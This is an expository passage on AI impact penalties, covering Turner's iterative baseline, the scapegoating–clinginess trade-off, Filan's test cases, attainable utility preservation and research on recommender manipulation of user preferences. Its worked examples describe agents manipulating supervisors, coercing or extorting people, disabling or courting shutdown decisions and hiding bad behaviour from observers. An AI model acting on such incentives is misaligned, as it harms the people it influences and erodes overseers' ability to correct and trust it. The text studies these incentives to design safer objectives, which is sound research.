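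Each player follows a policy, $\pi_H$ or $\pi_M$. Turner writes $\pi_M^{:t}$ for a machine that follows its policy for $t$ steps and then does nothing, so $\pi_M^{:0}$ is a machine that never acts. $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ is the set of all side effects, immediate and delayed, that occur when the two follow those policies. At first Turner treats side effects as separate items, such as "this vase broke", so $X - Y$ is the set of effects in $X$ but not in $Y$.

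In a one-off game, $M$ makes a single choice. Turner's example is a button that razes a city in exchange for a thousandth of a unit of utility. $M$ pays for

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M^{:0}),$$

which is everything that would not have happened had it done nothing. This is the initial inaction baseline, and it works here because the person has no later turn in which to respond.

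The next game lasts $T$ steps but is stationary, which means that earlier moves never change what actions are available later or what those actions do. Suppose that $M$ presses a button that lights a lamp, and that the person, who sees the lamp, presses a button of her own that floods a field. Had $M$ done nothing, she would have left her button alone, so the initial inaction baseline makes $M$ pay for the flood. Turner's remedy is to keep her choices as they were when she watched $M$ act, and to remove only $M$'s:

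$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\ \pi_M^{:0}).$$

Here $\pi_H|\pi_M$ is what the person does if she observes $M$ following its policy. She presses her button and the flood occurs in both runs, so the flood cancels out in the subtraction.

Real situations are rarely stationary. In Turner's example, $M$ pushes a vase to the left, and the person then decides to break it. She can break it only because $M$ has moved it. If the rule keeps her decision to strike but removes the push, she strikes an empty spot and the vase survives. The vase then breaks only in the run where $M$ acted, so the rule penalizes $M$ for her decision after all.

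Turner therefore makes the comparison one step at a time. For each step $t$, he runs $M$'s plan up to and including that step, runs it again up to the step before, and keeps what occurs only in the longer run. The result depends on what the person has supposedly seen. To keep her reaction out, both runs must use the choices that she would make if $M$ had stopped before step $t$. One way to write the difference is then

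$$D_t = \text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M^{:t-1},\ \pi_M^{:t}) - \text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M^{:t-1},\ \pi_M^{:t-1}).$$

In the vase example, $M$ pushes at step 1 and does nothing at step 2. The three rules compare the following runs.

| Rule | Run with $M$'s action | Run without it | What $M$ pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction baseline | $M$ pushes the vase, she breaks it | No push, she leaves the vase alone | The push and the breakage |
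| Stationary rule | $M$ pushes the vase, she breaks it | No push, she strikes at an empty spot | The push and the breakage |
| Iterative rule, step 1 | $M$ pushes the vase, she behaves as if it hadn't | No push, she leaves the vase alone | The push |
| Iterative rule, step 2 | The vase has already moved, she breaks it | The vase has already moved, she breaks it | Nothing |

The differences $D_t$ still include some side effects that never happen. If $M$ pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, the run that stops after the push ends with a broken vase, although the full plan doesn't. So Turner makes $M$ pay only for items that also occur, at the same time step, in the actual outcome:

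$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)\ \cap\ \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} D_t.$$

The union $\cup$ combines the differences from all steps into one set, and the intersection $\cap$ keeps only those that really happen. The number of runs grows with the length of the plan, but not with the number of people $H$ represents.

Exact matching also prevents $M$ from using a disaster that was coming anyway to avoid a penalty. If an asteroid is due to hit the Earth, $M$ escapes the penalty for an equal catastrophe only if it does the same damage to the same objects at the same moment. But exact matching can excuse too much. Suppose $M$ knocks a vase off a shelf, and a person lunges for it, slows its fall and then drops it. The vase breaks one step later than it would have without her, so the real crash no longer matches the one in the comparison, and $M$ is not penalized for it.

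Krakovna welcomed the iterative rule at first because it penalizes the agent once for each action. She soon objected that it would miss delayed effects, such as when $M$ puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks several steps later. Turner answered that each run continues long after $M$ has stopped (later papers call this an inaction rollout), so the breakage is counted at the step where $M$ put the vase on the belt. He admitted that he hadn't explained this in his original argument.

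She also suggested replacing the person's policy with a policy for the whole environment, since other processes react to an agent too. The penalty then depends heavily on who or what counts as a player. For example, suppose $M$ puts a vase on a belt with a sensor that starts the belt only when something lands on it. $M$ gets the full penalty for what happens to the vase if the belt counts as an object, but no penalty if the belt counts as a player, because its starting is then a reaction.

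Turner assumed that the designer can identify every relevant agent in the environment. He thought this would be hard to do robustly but saw no way around it. $M$ also has to predict people and consequences perfectly. The method also needs an account of what a person "would do" in impossible situations, because in the longer run at step 1, the person behaves as though she hadn't seen a push that happened in front of her.

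### Getting other people to do it

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the iterative rule achieves. A robot gets a reward of 1 for clearing a path blocked by a vase. If the robot moves the vase, the resident will break it unless the robot locks her out of the room. The penalty is 0.1 for a moved vase, 0.5 for a locked door and 5 for a broken vase.

| Plan | Score with the initial inaction baseline | Score with the iterative rule |
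|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Move the vase and let her break it | 1 − 0.1 − 5 = −4.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Move the vase and lock her out | 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

With the initial inaction baseline, the robot does best by locking her out. Turner had solved clinginess in the sense that, with the iterative rule, the robot does best by leaving her free to do as she likes with the vase.

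The robot could instead have a bad goal that earns it 1 if the vase ends up broken. If the robot broke the vase itself, it would score 1 − 5 = −4 under either rule, so it won't do that. But under the iterative rule it can move the vase to where she will break it, and score 0.9. This is scapegoating, escaping the penalty by getting other people to produce the effect. The robot scores the same 0.9 as before because the rule treats her act the same whether the robot provoked it as a side effect or on purpose.

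Turner distinguished two forms of coercion. An agent that can affect people only through what they observe can still threaten them with something so bad that they carry out its plan. An agent that can also act on their bodies and brains has more direct means of coercion. Under the rule, both count as a person's choice. Turner considered adding a penalty for eliminating people but doubted that anyone could define it robustly. It would also leave the other kinds of coercion available.

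If a penalty holds the agent responsible for everything that follows from its actions, the agent gains by taking away other people's freedom to act. If it holds people responsible for their own acts instead, the designer is assuming that the agent can't corrupt them. Turner saw these options as the ends of a continuum, though he did not claim to have proved that every penalty lies on it. He asked how anyone could distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for her own reasons, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

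He did identify agents for which the iterative rule seems safe. One is an agent whose goal is already right, since it has no reason to make people do harm. Another is an agent that can affect people only through what they observe, and that knows these people are indifferent to every outcome and so can't be threatened or bribed. These cases offer little reassurance, because designers want an impact penalty for agents whose goals may be wrong, and Turner conceded that such agents would mostly stay dangerous under his rule.

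He also had a hunch that a better rule might resemble the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player gets the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. In the vase example, the robot alone would just move the vase, and the resident alone would leave it where it is. The vase breaks only once both have joined, so the breakage is attributed to whoever joins second. Each joins second in half of the orders, so the robot's share is half the penalty for the breakage, or 2.5. Its score is then 1 − 0.1 − 2.5 = −1.6, so it leaves the vase alone.

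Turner did not develop the idea, and it seems to need more work. If a plan needs all ten of its participants, including the robot, each one's share is a tenth. The robot is then penalized 0.5 for a harm of 5 and scores 0.4. It could make a harmful plan worthwhile by spreading it over more people. The shares also stay the same if the other nine participants are acting under threat.

### Is freezing people a small effect?

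Krakovna agreed that the iterative rule rewards manipulation, and thought this could be very bad. She was less sure that an agent penalized for people's reactions would try to put people in stasis. She objected that stasis is itself a large effect, so the agent might instead learn to avoid undue influence.

Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset. In his notation, putting a person in stasis makes the set of side effects smaller, because she breaks no vases and moves no boxes. To penalize the agent for what she no longer does, the penalty must also count events that happen in the baseline but not in the actual world. But then it also penalizes the agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. An agent whose task was to rescue the vase could lower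 its penalty by breaking it afterwards.

Even a penalty that ignores missing events penalizes the actions an agent takes to maintain stasis, as when the robot above received a penalty of 0.5 for the lock. However, the reactions that stasis prevents would add up over time, so Krakovna's hope is most plausible for short tasks and for penalties that weigh interference with people heavily. But a designer who chooses that weight has begun to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, which is the judgement Turner hoped to avoid.

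Krakovna suggested that the real trade-off might be between incentives to offset and incentives to manipulate. The initial inaction baseline discourages manipulation because it keeps penalizing the agent for whatever a manipulated person does, but it also encourages the agent to undo its own past effects. The stepwise comparison in Turner's iterative rule removes that incentive but lets the agent cause effects through people without penalty. Krakovna wondered whether combining the two could avoid both problems.

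In the same discussion, Turner suggested a penalty that compares the actual world at each moment with how it would have changed had the agent never acted. He thought this might prevent both manipulation and stasis, but would tie the agent to one particular history of the world. Krakovna pointed out that it brings back offsetting. In her example, the agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everybody. Nobody is alive after the impact in the baseline, so everything people do after their rescue counts as a deviation, and the agent could reduce its penalty by stopping them.

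Later stepwise penalties with inaction rollouts come close to the combination that Krakovna asked for. They count a reaction at the step that provokes it, so a robot that talks someone into breaking a vase is penalized for the breakage while it is talking, if it can predict the person's reaction. Once the person has decided to break the vase, the breakage appears in the forecasts for both acting and doing nothing, and the robot gains nothing by trying to stop it. Krakovna made this argument to Turner in a later exchange. She granted that when the agent chooses its first action, it will still prefer whatever leads people to change fewer things in response. She called this "ex ante" clinginess, as opposed to the "ex post" kind that begins after the action, and considered it desirable on the whole because it also keeps the agent from shifting its effects onto something else.

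Turner accepted that this would be a good property in an agent that acted on it as a reasonable person would. A considerate builder, for example, drills at the hours that will disturb the fewest neighbours. But Turner worried about an agent that would constrain people's reactions as much as it could before starting its task. The timing of the charge therefore prevents one form of clinginess but not this one.

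### Two test cases

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who hosts AXRP, collected test cases for both sides of the trade-off. For each one, he gave his view of how a low-impact agent should behave and asked which penalties would lead to that behavior. Some of the cases are tricky, and he thought he had probably misjudged at least one or included at least one that was incoherent.

Coercing Impact tests for scapegoating. An agent's objective is highest if nanobots eat the world, but nearly as high if the agent makes a tasty sandwich. The agent can make the sandwich, release the nanobots itself, or say things to people that cause them to build the nanobots. It should make the sandwich. Under Turner's iterative rule, it would get people to build the nanobots, because their decision would not count against it. As far as Filan knew, however, an agent with any of the penalties published by then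 would make the sandwich. Those penalties count a world full of nanobots as an enormous change no matter who built them.

Supervisor Manipulation tests for the opposite fault. A supervisor gives a system one task a day. One evening, after finishing its work, the system learns enough to predict that the next day's task will be something drastic, such as causing a new ice age. It can either do nothing until morning or manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead.

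Filan was less certain of the right answer here. Some people have argued that a system should manipulate its users if a company sells copies to a great many of them and none of them should be able to transform the world. But he was nearly certain that the system should not do so when people have good reason to trust its operator. He had in mind an operator who represents a bargain among all the members of a large group, and a task that will affect all of them, such as making the Earth more habitable. As he understood the published penalties, all of them failed this test by default.

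This pattern is what Turner's argument predicts. If a penalty counts the nanobots no matter who builds them, it also counts the ice age no matter who orders it, and the system can avert the ice age by manipulating the person who gives the orders. Filan noted that most methods behaved well in both Coercing Impact and the sushi case, where an agent should let someone eat her lunch, and he concluded that they avoid the trade-off in some circumstances. The sushi case is weak evidence of that, however, because its diner doesn't react to the agent. Filan suspected that the workarounds fail for the supervisor because of a loop in which manipulation changes the instructions, which then change what the system does.

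A reader questioned whether stepwise baselines fail, arguing that if the supervisor is already going to order the ice age by the time the system realises it, the order is part of the baseline. Filan first answered that a system that does nothing will ignore the order, so the baseline has no ice age in it, and carrying out the order is still a huge deviation. He then withdrew this answer because many stepwise proposals assume that the system does nothing after its current action in both forecasts. In the evening, the supervisor asks for an ice age in one forecast and for lunch in the other, but the system sits still in both. Neither forecast contains an ice age, so manipulating the supervisor doesn't lower the penalty for that evening.

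This removes the incentive from the evening's comparison, but an agent that plans ahead also considers the next day. Suppose each completed task earns 1, and the penalties are 40 for the ice age, 0.1 for setting the table and 0.3 for manipulating the supervisor. If the agent leaves the supervisor alone, it will decline the ice age in the morning and score 0. If it manipulates her, it scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. An agent that cares only about today's task would lose 0.3 by manipulating her and gain nothing. So a stepwise baseline passes the test if the agent plans only to the end of each task, and may fail it if the agent also counts the rewards of future tasks. The reader had similarly conceded that the agent would still have an incentive to choose plans that people react to mildly.

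Filan named three ways to make a system pass reliably: limit its ability to predict future tasks, limit its ability to manipulate the supervisor, or build it to accept correction deliberately. None of these is an impact penalty. He did not think the failure was necessarily a terrible flaw, but he took it as a sign that low impact and willingness to accept correction can conflict.

### Measuring the agent's own abilities

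Turner at first took his argument as strong evidence that impact has no simple definition, but later came to think it was a mistake to ask about effects on the world at all. Starting from a set of effects means deciding which of them belong to the agent, and that decision leads to the trade-off. Attainable utility preservation, the measure from *Conservative Agency*, doesn't require this decision because it penalizes an agent for changes in how well it could pursue a range of auxiliary goals. When Turner first proposed the measure in 2018, he wrote that an agent with this penalty clearly has no incentive to scapegoat, and that non-trivial clinginess makes no sense for such an agent.

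The claim about scapegoating is mostly right. The formula doesn't treat people separately from the rest of the environment, so acting through them doesn't by itself reduce an agent's penalty. If an agent's words lead people to build nanobots that eat the world, its ability to pursue almost every auxiliary goal changes, and it receives the same penalty as if it had built them itself. This holds only if the agent foresees the reaction and the reaction happens within the period that the penalty covers. Turner himself listed "impact shunting", arranging for effects to arrive after that period, as a way to game the measure. The agent also receives no penalty if people do something terrible to each other that leaves it as able as before to pursue its auxiliary goals. This gap is unrelated to scapegoating, because the agent would also receive no penalty for doing the same thing itself.

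Turner gave several reasons why the penalty shouldn't make an agent clingy. The baseline is stepwise, so it changes along with the world. The penalty doesn't depend on the exact state of the world. The total penalty is a sum of absolute values, so the agent can't reduce it with later actions. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty.

That last reason settles the matter only for an agent with no task. An agent with a job to finish still saves on the penalty if people react less. One of Turner's own examples shows how strongly human reactions can enter the calculation. An agent expects with 95% probability that a person will switch it off, after which it can achieve nothing on any goal. It can disable the switch. With three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent keeps running, the penalty for disabling the switch is

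$$\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 0.95 \cdot (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.95.$$

Turner divides this by the impact of a small reference action, which he sets at 0.5, to get 1.9. No plan can earn more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone, as designers want. But the agent is also penalized if it shuts itself down, because there was a 5% chance that nobody would have shut it down. The penalty keeps the probability of shutdown close to its baseline by discouraging changes in either direction.

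Suppose the agent's honest work would annoy somebody and raise the chance of shutdown by ten percentage points. With the same goals and scaling, this adds 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 to the penalty. The agent avoids this increase if it can do the work without anyone noticing. Turner recognized this incentive and regarded it mostly as an advantage, since an agent that people will switch off for bad behavior has a strong reason to seek their approval. He also wrote that such an agent would cause small, bad effects only if it was practically certain that people would not find out. The agent therefore has a reason to hide its bad behavior as well as to behave well when people can see it.

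Turner listed "clinginess and concealment" among the strategies that could defeat the measure, and described both as ways to reduce the impact of people's reactions. To prevent them, he added a check he called intent verification. An agent incurs a penalty of 1.01, more than any plan can gain, for each action that doesn't make its main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. The check would stop a tidying robot from hiding old jars to keep the resident from throwing them out, because hiding them doesn't help it tidy.

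The check works less well where a person's reaction threatens the task. If the resident would stop the robot halfway through, distracting her beforehand makes a tidy kitchen more attainable. A robot with no impact penalty might distract her for that reason, so the action doesn't look like a trick to avoid the penalty. Turner had not proved that the check would catch every such strategy, and he presented his confidence in it as a conjecture. His gridworld experiments don't settle the matter either, since the one he labelled a test of clinginess was the sushi world.

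So the measure avoids scapegoating, one side of the trade-off, by penalizing the agent for everything that changes its abilities, including what people do. This puts it near the clingy end of Turner's continuum, though it is milder than an initial inaction baseline. People's reactions matter only if they affect what the agent can do, and once the agent has acted, it has no further reason to hold anyone back. But it still has an incentive to manage people's reactions before it acts, and this incentive is strongest for the reactions that designers most want to keep free, such as a decision to switch the agent off.

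Threats are a harder case for the measure. In the discussion under *Impact Measure Desiderata*, Turner's list of requirements for impact penalties, one participant noted that causing extreme suffering may take very little physical change, perhaps less than the ordinary work of reaching a goal. Extortion might then be the lowest-impact way to reach it. The reply was that the agent would have to extort the people in charge of it, could not keep this secret from them, and would therefore be penalized. The participant answered that the agent could extort some other group and demand their silence, or force its supervisors to leave it running until they would have switched it off anyway.

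In that last version, the chance of shutdown at each moment is the same as in the baseline, so the agent avoids the largest part of the penalty. It may still be penalized for the power it gains, because people who will obey any order make an agent better at nearly every auxiliary goal, and the measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. But a threat that forces one person to do one thing, and gives the agent no power over her afterwards, might change those abilities very little.

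## Can a penalty separate acceptable influence from manipulation?

Suppose a vase stands in a robot's way, and the robot wants the vase's owner to move it. The robot could ask her, falsely tell her that the table is about to collapse, or point a gun at her. If she moves the vase to the same place each time, a penalty that compares only the positions of objects is the same in all three cases. Turner's question about the person who breaks a vase at gunpoint is about what else a penalty would have to take into account.

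Courts have long had to decide who pays for harm that passed through somebody else's decision. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the principles they found in court decisions and ordinary speech. People trace harm back through natural events and reflexes, but they normally stop at an act done freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the relevant facts. Such an act breaks the causal chain, so whoever acted earlier did not cause the harm. An act done under threat or because of a lie does not break the chain. By this standard, the owner alone causes the harm if the robot merely asks, but the robot is a cause if it lies or threatens.

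A penalty built on this principle would penalize an agent for a human reaction only when the person's choice was not free and informed. That falls between the two ends of Turner's continuum. The agent would have no reason to restrain people who act freely, and it could not avoid the penalty by threatening or deceiving people into acting for it. It could still pay someone to break a vase, because a person who does so for money acts freely. The law covers the person who pays under separate rules on accomplices, which depend on what that person intended. It also holds some people responsible for other people's free acts that they had a duty to guard against. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for a theft because he had left his client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper.

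Words like "threat" and "duty" contain judgements about what people owe each other. Suppose the robot says it will stop watering the owner's plants unless she moves the vase. This is a threat if watering the plants is its job, but closer to an offer if it has been doing her a favour. No measurement of the room would distinguish the two cases. Researchers have mostly worked on parts of the problem that look easier to formalise, such as the agent's reasons for influencing a person, or what that person can do and knows afterwards.

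### Taking away the reason to influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, focused on the agent's reasons for acting. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical for a designer to rank them and a system that gains by changing them could do a lot of damage. Leaving beliefs out of the reward doesn't protect them. A news app rewarded for each click can still gain by changing its users' opinions, because those opinions affect what they click on.

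To find such incentives, Farquhar and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what affects what. It includes the agent's decision $A$, the delicate state $Z$, the rest of the world $S$ and the reward. If a chain of arrows runs from $A$ through $Z$ to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to control $Z$. If no chain does, it has none. The researchers can't remove the arrows from the world, so they remove them from the calculation that the agent optimises. It scores an action $a$ by

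$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the total reward if the agent takes $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. It is calculated as though the delicate state had the values $Z_{\bar a}$ it would have had under a default action $\bar a$, such as inaction. An impact penalty would subtract reward when the person's mind departs from this baseline. A path-specific objective calculates the task reward as though her mind had not departed from it, so the agent neither gains nor loses reward from the departure.

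In the first test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does this. Farquhar and colleagues marked the person's position as delicate and held it at its current value in the calculation. The short route then counts as blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long route.

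They also ran a version in which the agent had a 10% chance of making a random move at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then used the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Measured by a corrected reward that deducts 11 for barging, the ordinary agent scored −1, the error-prone one 0.9 and the one that made no errors 1. So the agent responds to changes in the delicate state without trying to cause them. It is not clingy, because it gains nothing by keeping people where they are. (It also gains nothing by pulling anyone out of the river.)

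This distinguishes two robots that Turner's iterative rule treated alike, one that moves a vase only to clear a path and one that moves it so that the resident will break it. If the designer marks the resident's decisions as delicate, the second robot must calculate as though she would leave the vase alone, and so gains nothing by moving it. The first robot still earns its reward for clearing the path. But it is not penalized if the resident then breaks the vase, even if it could easily have foreseen this.

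The method does not distinguish asking from threatening. Whether the robot politely asks the owner to move the vase or threatens her with a gun, it gets credit when she moves it unless her decisions are marked as delicate. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of a person's mind an agent may deliberately influence. In their second test, Farquhar and colleagues marked users' preferences as delicate but left their loyalty to a service unprotected, reasoning that it is wrong to try to change people's tastes but fine to win them over with good service.

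That test used a simulated content recommender, in which neural networks recommended articles from ten topics to ten types of user over 2,000 steps. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The researchers tried three estimates of how preferences would have developed by default: the effect of random recommendations, a rule that slightly increases each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and the initial preferences. Penalties based on all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though random recommendations worked marginally better. Accuracy hardly fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

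Even a recommender that chose at random still shifted people's preferences, and an accurate one shifted them faster because it kept showing them the same topics. An agent can therefore change people systematically without any incentive to do so. For the method to make an agent safe, the delicate state also has to be "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the protection a website offers by making users type a file store's name before deleting it, which prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion. Their method suits things that, unlike most fragile objects, survive accidents but not deliberate attack.

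Political beliefs might be stable in this sense, since most people keep thinking for themselves while others pull them in many directions. But if the content that interests a user most also happens to radicalise him, a recommender will radicalise him even if its objective ignores his politics. Farquhar and colleagues saw no way to prove stability in general, and noted that several earlier methods had implicitly assumed it. Their objective is also hard to compute. Beyond a single time step, no experiment on the real system can measure an action's effect along only some of its causal paths, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

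### An inaction baseline for tastes

An alternative is to measure how people's preferences change and penalize the system for the change, regardless of why the system caused it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for recommenders that use reinforcement learning to keep users engaged over a long period. Such a system can increase engagement by making people's tastes easier to satisfy.

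A designer first needs to predict how a new recommender would change people. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what the users chose. Preferences aren't in these records, so the network infers them using an assumed rule for how people choose among items. It can then simulate a user step by step, predicting a choice, adding it to her history and updating her preferences.

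The designer then names some "safe shifts", changes in preference that seem unlikely to be harmful. Carroll and colleagues used two. In one, the user keeps the preferences she started with. In the other, she develops the preferences she would have had with a recommender that picks items at random. They would have liked to know how people's tastes develop when they have access to all content and full control over what they become, and random recommendations were a practical substitute. If $x_t$ is the item that the user picks at step $t$, $u_t^{\pi}$ her preferences under recommender $\pi$, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ her preferences under the safe shift, the distance is

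$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Each product is an item's value under one set of preferences. If a video is worth 0.9 under a user's current preferences but would have been worth 0.2 under the preferences she would otherwise have had, it adds 0.7. In training, the system is rewarded for each item's value under her current preferences, her original preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations.

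Carroll and colleagues noted the parallel with the side-effects literature. A user's original tastes are a starting-state baseline, and random recommendations are a version of the initial inaction baseline, applied to a person's mind instead of a physical environment. They tested the idea on simulated users. These users started with similar tastes and became more predictable if their tastes moved towards certain other tastes. The table shows the total value of the items that users chose.

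| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty produced the most engagement, but its users got nothing from what they watched, judged by their original tastes. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and considerably raised the value by the other two standards. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the penalised system was trained on the same sum that the table reports. The more useful result is that the penalty still worked when the system trained only on simulated users from the learned model, with a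 true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 without the penalty. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly but put the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than twice its true score, so a designer who relied on the model would have underestimated how badly that system treated people.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers had chosen a setting in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Real users may also change for more complicated reasons, such as shifts in their beliefs about the world.

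The penalty does not depend on how a preference changed. If a good suggestion leads a listener to discover jazz, the distance may grow as much as if the system had worn her down with repetition. Carroll and colleagues accepted this and described their approach as risk-averse, because a list of safe shifts will leave out many harmless ones. The penalty also brings back some clinginess. A single item can satisfy all three standards most easily if the user's tastes stay close to what they were, so the recommender has some reason to discourage changes she would make for good reasons of her own.

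The designer chooses the safe policy, and no policy is neutral. Even random recommendations depend on what is in the catalogue. If two thirds of a video library were gambling advertisements, the "natural" change in a user's tastes would be the change produced by watching mostly gambling advertisements. The designer also chooses how to weight the three standards. Carroll and colleagues weighted them equally.

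### Which preferences should count?

Even a perfect forecast of someone's preferences doesn't determine which of those preferences the AI should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

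Their model gives a person many possible reward functions $R_\theta$. The label $\theta$ stands for her cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. The AI's actions can change $\theta$. Over $H$ steps, a policy $\pi$ influences her if

$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\;\neq\;P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

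where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. This is the initial inaction baseline again, now with no tolerance at all. A polite request to move a vase changes what the owner believes, so it counts as influence, as a threat does. The definition identifies influence and leaves its legitimacy for a separate decision.

An example shows why that decision can't be derived from the mathematics. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values being shown them at −100, but once they have drawn him in, he values it at 100. The AI maximises the total reward that Bob gives, step by step. It loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so over three or more steps it does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one.

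In the original story, most readers will think that only Bob's original preferences should count. If Bob is instead a heavy drinker who resents any encouragement to stop but is grateful once he has stopped, the influence may look desirable, even though all the numbers are the same. As Carroll and colleagues pointed out, the formal structure of such a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective. The same is true of Turner's gunpoint question, where two cases can have identical states, actions and payoffs and still differ in whether the influence was legitimate.

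They compared eight objectives and found a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI can ignore everything she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | She may be unable to change her mind |
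| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often only inaction is left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Some manipulation pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | A version of her that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
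| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the AI could bring about | Often only inaction is left |

The natural shifts objective, which resembles both the path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty on preference shifts, fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. Without the AI, he would keep the ambition. An AI that judges by the preferences he would have had therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every day of it at −10. Calculating as though his preferences were unaffected removes the AI's incentive to change them on purpose, but it also makes the AI disregard his misery.

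Another common suggestion is to shorten the period over which an AI plans. This rules out manipulation that takes longer than that period, and it can remove the incentive for slow manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also studied the case where an AI can irreversibly move a person from one reward function to another. They proved that if the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always make the change. However, shortening the period doesn't prevent manipulation that works immediately. Clickbait wins a click now but loses the user's trust later, so an AI that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while an AI that plans further may not.

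ParetoUD comes closest to a penalty that permits good influence. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".) It accepts a policy only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\geq\;EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every } \theta,$$

meaning that every version of the person that the AI could bring about expects to do at least as well as with no AI at all. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one that no other acceptable policy beats for some versions without being worse for others. A tutor whose pupil would be glad of the lessons both before and after them can teach. Bob's AI can only do nothing, because his natural self objects to every conspiracy theory.

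This gives a veto to versions of Bob who would exist only if the AI created them. An AI that could turn Bob into a fanatic has to satisfy the fanatic too. A more persuasive AI can create more of these versions, so it may have fewer acceptable policies. That could be an advantage in a dangerous system, but it makes the objective least usable for the most capable systems. Someone still has to define inaction and decide which changes count as changes in Bob and which as changes in the world around him.

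### Charging for harm to what people can do

The owner at gunpoint is worse off than the owner who gets a polite request, whatever happens to her preferences. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, built an objective on effects of this kind. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can still do. A considerate agent looks at how well other people will be able to pursue their own goals once it has finished. On its last step, which leads to state $s'$, its reward is

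$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the task reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $V(s')$ the reward that someone else can expect from $s'$ onwards. The agent doesn't know exactly who will come or what they will want, so it averages over possible functions $V$ with probabilities $P(V)$. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much it values its own reward and other people's. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines negative side effects by what they do to other agents' ability to act, and uses automated planning to minimise them.

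In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop that needed a key, and there was only one key. Each action cost 1. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and a very small $\alpha_2$, the first agent left with the key. It scored −24, and the second agent, which could not finish, scored −123. Returning the key cost the first agent 1 and raised the second agent's score by 90, to −33, so the first agent returned it once $\alpha_2$ exceeded 1/90, or about 0.011. With $\alpha_2$ above 1, the first agent let the second go first, and their scores swapped. Most of the benefit therefore required an $\alpha_2$ only slightly above 0.011.

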